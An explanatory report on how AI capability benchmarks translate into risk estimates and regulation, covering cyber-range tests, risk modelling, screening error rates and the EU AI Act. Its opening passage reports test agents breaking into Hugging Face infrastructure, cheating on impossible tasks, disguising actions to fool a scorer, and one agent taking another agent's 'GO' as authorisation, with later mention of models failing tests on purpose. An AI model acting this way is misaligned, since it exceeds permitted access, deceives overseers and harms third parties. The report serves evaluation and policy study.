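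OpenAI had also left out many of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. In later tests, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning wasn't running during the original tests either. OpenAI says the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this claim with hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than a test on new incidents would be.

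People could have stopped the agents earlier. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet in late May, but the people who responded to a security problem in early July didn't realise how significant this was. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The warnings came from watching what the models did outside their assigned tasks, and they predicted the incident better than any score could.

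In July, the 198 unsolved tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Testers normally take a failure as a sign that a model lacks an ability, so those same tasks would make the models look less dangerous. Testers can reduce this kind of cheating by removing impossible tasks and giving the model an acceptable way to stop, which OpenAI now trains its models to use.

Agents also successfully disguised some of their actions, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. The disguises seem to have been meant to deceive the scoring program rather than people, but they would also have misled a human tester who relied on those transcripts.

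### Being good at hacking and being secure

Some of the agents had doubts. One recognised that it had no permission to harm real infrastructure and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued. It could not reliably tell who was entitled to give it orders, even though it was skilled enough to attack a company.

In *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), Gary McGraw and three co-authors at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a non-profit research group, argue that a model that does well on security tasks isn't necessarily secure. For example, a company might choose the highest scorer on a hacking benchmark to look for flaws in its network, then find that an attacker can redirect the model by planting a message in a file. The model's hacking skill would then make the damage worse.

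McGraw compares security benchmarks with penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break into its systems. In a statement from BIML (2026), he calls such testing a "badness-ometer" that tops out at "who knows?". If the hired hackers get in, the system is insecure, but if they fail, it may still have flaws they missed. Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same limit, since a model that fails on a simulated network may still be able to attack a real one of that type.

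The paper also claims more broadly that benchmarks don't work at all for measuring AI capabilities. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. This is a good reason to check how a model earned its score, but scores can still be meaningful, especially in hacking tests, where cheating can itself take hacking skill.

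BIML recommends using benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks, never as security ratings. To judge whether a system is secure, it would examine how the system was built, including where the training data came from, and what happens inside the model. That advice is sound for a company deciding whether to trust a model. But range results are relevant evidence for a government that wants to know whether a model could help attackers.

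### Have attacks increased with the scores?

The most direct data come from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers had used AI. The list includes both break-ins and fraud with faked voices and videos.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did at least some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
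| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Reports have clearly risen along with scores, but the list counts published reports, not attacks. Security companies now look harder for signs of AI, and journalists are keener to write about them. Only 57 of the 289 incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers. Growth in reports also hasn't sped up, while growth in AISI's time horizons has. Reports tripled from 2024 to 2025, and at the current pace, the total for 2026 will be about 200, two and a half times the total for 2025.

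The rising share of attacks that AI carried out itself is better evidence of a real change. If people had only become better at noticing AI, they would have found more attacks of every kind, and the share wouldn't necessarily have risen. The rise could still be exaggerated if publishers prefer stories about AI acting alone.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. Moving around inside a network is a large part of what AISI's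 ranges test, so most of these attackers were using AI for something else.

Anthropic also found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. It takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That would be uplift, but the study didn't compare them with similar people who didn't use AI. It also includes only accounts that Anthropic detected and could study in detail, and better detection could have changed which attackers it caught.

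THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes other research from the summer of 2026, which suggests that AI has so far made attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already face. If so, the ordinary precautions AISI recommends, such as regular security updates and strict access controls, should still work against many of these attacks.

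Sceptics cite GPT-5.5 as a reason not to infer danger from cyber scores. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is good evidence against the idea that reaching a certain score quickly leads to disaster. It is weaker evidence that the capability is harmless, because safeguards may have stopped some attackers and others may have needed time to learn what the model could do.

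Defenders can use the same capability. Mythos Preview identified more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in its first month, and each one that a software maker fixes is one fewer for attackers to use. But safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face discovered the attack in July, it first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help fend off the agents.

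## How can a score be turned into an estimate of risk?

Even a hacking test that closely matched real attacks would produce only a score. Estimating the damage from that score requires a risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI model's capability to a harm and assigns a probability to each step.

Engineers have built risk models for decades. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts broke a catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, estimated how likely each one was, and combined those estimates into a probability for the whole failure. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced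 AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the same definition to AI.

### An attack in five steps

For deliberate misuse, the basic formula is:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

An attack usually has several steps and fails if any step fails. Its chance of success is therefore the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

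Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker without AI has a 0.5 chance of succeeding at each. The whole attack succeeds 0.5⁵, or 3%, of the time. If AI raises the chance at every step to 0.8, the attack succeeds 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. If 20 groups each try twice a year and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected damage rises from about $1.25 million a year to about $13 million.

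Now suppose that one of the five steps has only a 0.05 chance of success, perhaps because it requires a material that is hard to get. Suppose also that AI doesn't help with this step. When the other four rise from 0.5 to 0.8, overall success rises from 0.3% to 2%, and expected damage from about $125,000 to $820,000. Expected damage has grown more than sixfold, but the attack still fails about 98% of the time. If a later model raises the hard step's chance from 0.05 to 0.5, overall success rises from 2% to 20%.

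Equal gains in score can therefore come with very different increases in risk. A benchmark that covered only the four easier steps would measure the first improvement but not the second, which leads to far more damage.

An attacker may also have a way around the hard step. If the attacker can try two independent methods, with chances *a* and *b* of working, the chance that at least one works is *a* + *b* − *ab*. Adding a second method with a 0.5 chance to the original one at 0.05 raises the chance of getting past the step to 0.525. An analyst who overlooked the second method would underestimate the risk by a factor of about ten. Such oversights are a serious problem for AI because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the classical methods assume that analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. That assumption is realistic for a reactor with known parts but much less so for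 a model that people can use for almost anything.

### Asking experts what a score means

A risk model needs probabilities, which a benchmark doesn't supply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes calculating them directly from an AI model's capabilities as the ideal, but uses expert estimates instead, as the nuclear industry does for many of its risks.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to turn benchmark scores into risk estimates for the malware step of a hypothetical cyberattack. A criminal group uses targeted emails to trick its way into a large company's systems, installs malware, and steals data or money. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group would succeed at the malware step 25% of the time without AI.

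The experts looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, and these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest the criminals' AI could solve. Each expert made an estimate alone, discussed it in one of two groups, and then made a second estimate.

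Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, but the final estimates for the hardest puzzle come from only five. Overall, the experts thought the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. They thought a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts behind that last range disagreed sharply. For the hardest puzzle, the three experts in one group gave 70, 70 and 75%, and the two in the other both gave 38%. The average is 58%, which is not close to anyone's estimate. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware development is messier than a puzzle, because many problems are connected, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Part of the gap may come from the group discussions, since people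 moved towards the others in their group. One member of the first group went from 40 to 55% on the second-hardest puzzle after hearing the others.

Both groups had the same information about the benchmark but disagreed about whether solving puzzles is good evidence that a model can write working malware. More puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle this. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that measure the step in the risk model more directly, such as uplift trials.

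Optimists and pessimists differ by less than a factor of two on a single step (70% against 38%). But if they disagreed this much at each of five steps, their estimates for the whole attack would differ by a factor of more than 20.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, which led the pilot, has since tried the method on whole attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, AI can change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts link these factors to scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that earned their finders a reward.

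For each factor, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

Estimating risk this way takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine covered only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, and each made about 50 estimates for it. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

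The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared with the human experts' answers. For the chance of success at individual steps, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed most about the quantities, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their combined estimates were so skewed that the average loss lay above the middle half of the distribution. A few extreme possibilities therefore account for much of the expected harm, and anyone who doubted them would estimate far less.

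In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated risk. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs. But neither benchmark tests phishing or any other way of deceiving people, so this result depends more on the simulated experts' general beliefs about AI than on the scores. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes hinder a skilled attacker. But they also gave narrower ranges than those they were given for attacks without AI, and cutting off the high values lowers the average even when nothing else changes.

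The scenario of an attack on large infrastructure has a bottleneck like the one in the five-step example. The simulated experts estimated that the AI of October 2025 couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve everything in the benchmarks probably could. A developer who extrapolated the risk in a straight line from earlier scores would miss that jump. AISI's later hacking tests suggest that the best models have since become much better at hacking.

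Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could point to the particular estimate they dispute, which is hard to do when a risk is only described as "moderate". The pilot showed this advantage by revealing why the two groups disagreed. But stating a guess in dollars can also make people trust it more than they should.

In cybersecurity, researchers can at least check the estimates against real attacks, although the records are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. No such records exist for an engineered pandemic. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield only a very broad plausible range, not a clear line. Jackson and colleagues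 held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current methods for AI. One open question is how to tell whether a risk model is any good.

### From failure rates to exposure

There is much more data on common harms, but most of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed report little more than a pass or fail rate. Only 14 of the 36 that graded severity gave a principled reason for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Yu and colleagues propose borrowing from probabilistic risk assessment, an engineering method that combines how likely each failure is with how bad it would be.

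The simplest improvement is to multiply a model's failure rate by how often people make the request in question. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm requests in one benchmark and 95.1% of the hateful ones. In a large collection of real conversations, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. The model would therefore give about 1 harmful answer on self-harm and 7 hateful ones per 100,000 requests, although the two refusal rates look almost the same. (The paper also gives results for violence and sexual content, but these don't match its own formula.)

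Risk also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for Sol, mainly because the calculation attributed 59% of use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. These are estimates of exposure, not counts of people harmed, and they depend on assumptions about how often teenagers have such conversations.

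Yu and colleagues go all the way from a score to money in an example about copyright. They multiply five numbers for a medium-sized service that uses GPT-4 Turbo:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark failure rate on copyright requests | 0.6% |
| Share of queries that try to get round safeguards | 1% |
| Share of infringements that lead to legal action | 0.2% |
| Queries per year | 3.6 million |
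| Average damages | $31,591 |

The product is about $14,000 a year, rounded to $10,000. This is probably too high in one respect, because the 1% includes attempts to get round safeguards for any purpose, not just to obtain copyrighted text. It could also be too low if real users keep trying for longer than the benchmark does. Still, each factor comes from a source that someone could check and improve. The same calculation for a bioweapon would need the share of users planning an attack and the average damage of a successful one, which nobody can get from conversation logs or court records.

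### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

All these calculations treat the score as a fair measure of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A model that exploits a software flaw in a test can do at least that much, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been poorly elicited. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have got the best out of a model.

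In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of flaws of a common type on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have underestimated what the model could do.

Testers can also miss a dangerous ability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. A tester who tries 30 times has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 30 failures are compatible with a rate of nearly 10%. Even this limit applies only to the same task with the same scaffold.

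A success can also mislead if the model remembered the answer or cheated. Testers can usually detect this by examining how the model completed the task, but they can't tell from the record of a failure what the model would have achieved with a better scaffold.

Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that testers can rule out misuse without finding everything a model can do, as long as they find more than an attacker could. A developer can give its testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. If the model still fails at the task, that is much better evidence than a failure with a single prompt. It supports a limited claim, for example that criminals with a modest budget couldn't get help with the task from the public service.

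The limited claim fails if attackers obtain the model itself, because they can do everything the testers did and spend longer on it. The claim is therefore hard to defend for openly published models and for models whose developers can't prevent theft. A government with large resources might also outdo the testers. If the danger is that a model acts harmfully on its own, the model may use abilities that no human has managed to draw out, and it might fail tests on purpose. Further training can counter deliberate failure when humans have examples of the right answers to train on, but they have none for a kind of attack that nobody has invented yet.

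The other reply is to leave a margin for errors in the estimates, as Raman and colleagues recommend when setting limits on risk. Yu and colleagues point to the safety factors engineers use to build things stronger than they expect to need. A developer might tighten its safeguards when a model passes tests set well below the dangerous level, in case its real ability is higher than the tests suggest or the next version improves quickly.

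Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such a buffer will always be enough. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability could be smaller than expected, so a model could cross it between two tests. Both could also appear at once, for instance if one new technique improves both. In the Naptime case the success rate rose 14-fold, and few margins would have covered that. Developers could at least base the margin on past models, by recording how far people later improved on each model's first published score.

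Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but failing by a wide enough margin can still be strong evidence. GPT-2, for example, falls so far short that nobody seriously expects a better scaffold to let it design a weapon. Failure is much weaker evidence when a model solves most of the component tasks and fails only the last few.

### How often would a screening test be wrong?

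If tests can miss dangerous models and wrongly flag safe ones, a regulator would want to know how often each error happens. Doctors have the same problem when they screen patients for a disease. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that 5% of the models tested are dangerous.

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 90% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. It flags 45 of the dangerous models and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models and clears the other 855. Of the 140 models it flags, 45 (32%) are dangerous. Of the 860 it clears, 5 (about 0.6%) are dangerous. About two-thirds of the flags are false alarms because there are so many more safe models than dangerous ones.

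These results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous to begin with.

| Share of all models that are dangerous | Share of flagged models that are dangerous | Share of cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

As AI improves, the base rate of dangerous models among new releases presumably rises, which would make a clean result less reassuring even if the test stayed just as accurate. Poor elicitation has a similar effect. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models at a base rate of 5%, 2.8% of the models it cleared would be dangerous, which is not much better than the 5% one would assume without a test.

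Whether a 32% chance of danger justifies action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The test produces 95 false alarms for every 45 correct ones, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the action prevents at least 2.1 times as much harm when the alarm is correct as it causes when the alarm is false. This standard is easy to meet if the action is another month of testing, and harder to meet if it is a ban.

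A second test would help sort the flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 81% of the models flagged by both would be dangerous. But two biology benchmarks with the same question format may share faults, in which case the second adds little. This is why Murray and colleagues, in their pilot study on malware, recommended combining methods with unrelated weaknesses.

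Nobody yet knows what share of dangerous AI models a test catches, what share of safe ones it wrongly flags, or what the base rate is. The 90%, 10% and 5% are only illustrations. To measure the first two, researchers would need a set of models that they already knew to be dangerous or safe without relying on the test. They would also have to decide what counts as dangerous, since a model that is harmless behind good safeguards can be a threat without them.

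The base rate can't come from past releases alone either, because the models that most need testing are more capable than any before them. For hacking, researchers could start from the models that attackers are known to have used, although a model with no such record may have had better safeguards or fewer users. For biology, the natural standard would be a laboratory trial, but no published trial appears to have shown that any model is dangerous.

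## How do laws and company policies use capability scores?

The EU's AI Act and California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models mostly single out models by the amount of computation used to train them, then require their developers to look for dangers. None of these laws sets a benchmark score above which a model counts as dangerous. Company policies usually describe dangerous capabilities in words, and staff decide from scores and other evidence whether a model has them.

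The EU has come closest to giving capability scores a formal role. Its law provides for benchmarks, and outside experts have advised the European Commission on how it could use them.

### Two routes into the EU's strictest class

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Companies may still put these models on the market, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

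One of Article 51's two routes into this class is for models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. "Indicators and benchmarks" are among the tools for judging this. The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has the burden of proof, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

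Under the second route, the Commission decides, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider, including benchmark results, the training data, the tools the model can use and the number of users.

According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This high standard requires what testing specialists call predictive validity, at every step from score to harm. General scores meet part of it, since Epoch AI's index predicts METR's time horizons well, but nobody seems to have shown that any benchmark strongly predicts systemic risk.

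Lawyers can also read the Act as requiring more than high capability. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to things such as public health and safety. On this reading, a very capable model with no such impact carries no systemic risk. Article 51, however, classifies a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities alone. The first reading remains possible under the Commission's FAQ, which allows a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold to argue that the model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons".

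The European Commission can add benchmarks to Article 51 without a new law, but the text in force in July 2026 includes none, and the Commission does not seem to have published any addition since. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable criterion for now. Under the guidelines, a provider that contests its model's classification can submit actual or forecast benchmark results as evidence. The Commission may also later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

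Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers. Later that month it asked more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, and in October it was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the rules.

### A formula for "high-impact capabilities"

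*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for using benchmarks. It is one of six studies by outside experts that the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, published in October 2025. None of the studies represents the Commission's position.

The regulator would first choose a varied set of benchmarks. Each should be widely accepted, public and not yet saturated, and should test general capabilities rather than particular failings. As a rough guide, running it should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest six:

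- MMLU-Pro (general knowledge)
- GPQA-Diamond (science)
- the hardest level of MATH
- HumanEval (programming)
- 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified
- a short version of MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering

Next, the regulator would run the benchmarks on many models, from weak to strong, and weight each one by its contribution to the first principal component. Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this with the first four benchmarks and 33 models, and got this formula, in which each score is a fraction between 0 and 1:

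score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator would then pick a model it considers borderline and use that model's score as the threshold. The trial used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk, but say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice. The formula ranks models but does not identify the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

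Providers would run the cheapest tests first to save money. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for instance, would need no further testing. The regulator would review the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions for running the tests every six months.

An invented example shows how the scheme works. Suppose that the weights add up to 1, which makes the result a simple weighted average.

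| Test | Weight | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.3 | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Science | 0.3 | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Mathematics | 0.2 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Programming | 0.2 | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 64% | 70% | 62% |

Model A scores above the reference model's 64%, so it has high-impact capabilities. Model B doesn't, although it is the best of the three at mathematics. Each test's weight depends on how closely its scores correlate with scores on the other tests across many models, not on how dangerous the skill is. In the real trial, the weights were almost equal once adjusted for scale, at 23 to 26% each.

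### What saturation and errors do to it

Suppose two later models score 97% and 98% on all four tests. The second may be far more capable, but its average is only one point higher. If the regulator sets the threshold at 98%, which model has extra duties will depend on a few questions. Leaving the threshold at 64% means that, over time, the class will include many models that are far behind the most advanced ones.

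The suggested tests were already close to this point in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95% on MATH and 97% on HumanEval, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might no longer distinguish between the best models. They suggested replacing a benchmark once the three most capable models came within one percentage point of its maximum. Under this rule alone, the regulator would never replace SWE-bench Verified if its faulty problems kept every model at about 84%. They would let the regulator lower the maximum, but the regulator would first have to know about the faults, and OpenAI published its audit only in 2026.

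Replacing a benchmark also means calculating new weights and retesting the reference models, and scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. As better models appear and the threshold rises, older models drop out of the class, even though a model that could help someone build a weapon in January can still do so in July. A better formula wouldn't prevent this, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing models with one another.

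The trial also produced some implausible results. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73.3% on MATH, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept with many known failures, so these errors don't refute the method. But DeepSeek-R1's score would have exempted it from the extra duties, and a regulator couldn't have told from the score alone that the test had gone wrong.

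Hobbhahn and colleagues consider the ranking robust because removing any one of the four benchmarks left about 96% of pairs of models in the same order. But the pairs near the threshold matter most. Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05, and four more correct answers on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would have put it over. Hobbhahn and colleagues also cite the stable rankings in the ImageNot experiment, but Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the paper on it, says this result doesn't extend to combined rankings of language models.

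A provider near the threshold would also have a reason to score low. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the fear of looking incompetent to discourage this, since customers see the same benchmarks. They would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator used the provider's stated method and got a much higher score, the regulator's score would count. Cheating would be easiest on tests of agents, where a provider has more freedom in how it sets up the model.

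### Adding safety benchmarks

One of the three, Joaquin Vanschoren, wrote a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), about what the formula leaves out. He argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still help with a cyberattack. He would therefore classify models by their general capabilities and by their harmful tendencies, which safety benchmarks measure.

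Because thorough safety testing is expensive, he proposes two tiers of tests. Every general-purpose model would get the cheap capability tests, plus quick tests for manipulating people and escaping human control. Models that exceeded a capability threshold or raised concerns would then get targeted tests, for example on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Any model intended for a sensitive use, such as medical diagnosis, would also get targeted tests, even if its general score was low.

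This is a sensible way to divide a testing budget. For most models, the first tier needs general scores only to show that the model is far behind the frontier, and they are fairly reliable for that.

The second tier is less ready because safety benchmarks, as Vanschoren acknowledges, are immature and cover only some of the risks. Some of the benchmarks he lists also measure capability as much as behaviour. His example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, and for manipulation he includes TruthfulQA, on which scores closely follow capability. If the regulator relied on tests like these, the second criterion would partly repeat the first.

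### A biology model that the scheme would miss

ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, is a hard case for all these rules. It has 98 billion parameters, was trained on billions of natural proteins, and can design new ones. Its developers used it to make a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Training it took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

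General benchmarks wouldn't measure what ESM3 can do. It works with the sequences, structures and functions of proteins and can't answer exam questions in English, so it would fail the 65% screen on MMLU-Pro regardless of its skill in biology. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise the general problem, noting for example that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

ESM3 probably isn't a general-purpose model under the Act. The Commission's guidelines normally require training compute above 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. ESM3 meets only the first condition. The guidelines don't mention ESM3, but they exclude a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to simulate physical systems, and the same reasoning seems to apply. If so, the Commission couldn't designate ESM3 as a systemic risk. Vanschoren's exception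 for sensitive uses wouldn't cover it either, because his scheme applies only to general-purpose models.

This does not mean that ESM3 is dangerous. Someone who designs a protein on a computer still has to make it and get it to work, and EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and certain dangerous organisms before training the small version it published openly. But a low general capability score would not be evidence that a model like this is safe.

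In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for most models, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order covered the protein model ESM3, which used ten times the lower figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A special threshold for biology needs no benchmark and is easy to apply, but it also covers protein models that are no use to an attacker.

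### Compute and number of users

The main advantage of compute is that providers know it early. They plan how much to buy, so they can often notify the Commission before training is complete. They can run benchmarks only once a model is at least partly trained, and can count users only once people are using it.

However, models trained with more compute don't always score higher on benchmarks. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, almost four times the EU's threshold. The model scored only 0.52 in Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, well below GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, well above GPT-4o. DeepSeek says that its model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about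 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

With GPT-4o as the reference model, the compute rule would have included Llama and left out DeepSeek-V3, and the benchmark formula would have done the opposite. The formula is probably the better guide to capability here, because DeepSeek-V3 achieved more with less computation. Neither criterion measures how much either model would help an attacker.

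A model's risk also depends on how many people use it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Röttger and colleagues are mostly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view has a small effect on each person, but with millions of users it could sway public debate, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think such harms are almost certainly occurring already, but that reach alone couldn't plausibly cause a catastrophe.

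One proposal would require large providers to report each month how many people in the EU have sent a model more than a set number of requests. Downloads and online mentions are poor substitutes because they don't show how many people use a model. Providers' counts can also be too low, since one business customer may run an app with thousands of users. The companies behind such apps would therefore have to report as well.

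Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model for their own private use, because there are too few to affect a count in the millions. That is reasonable for studying bias, but for deliberate misuse it excludes the people who can most easily remove a model's safeguards.

### The Code of Practice and the American laws

For models in the EU's systemic-risk class, most large providers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

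The Code covers four main risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It accepts benchmarks as evidence, along with expert probing, simulations and trials with human participants. Signatories must define measurable risk levels in terms of capabilities, but they choose the levels and tests themselves.

Under the Code, benchmark scores also help determine when a provider can do less testing. A provider may treat a new model as no riskier than one it has already assessed if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks. The provider and the regulator therefore both rely on these benchmarks to detect improvements, which a saturated benchmark can't do.

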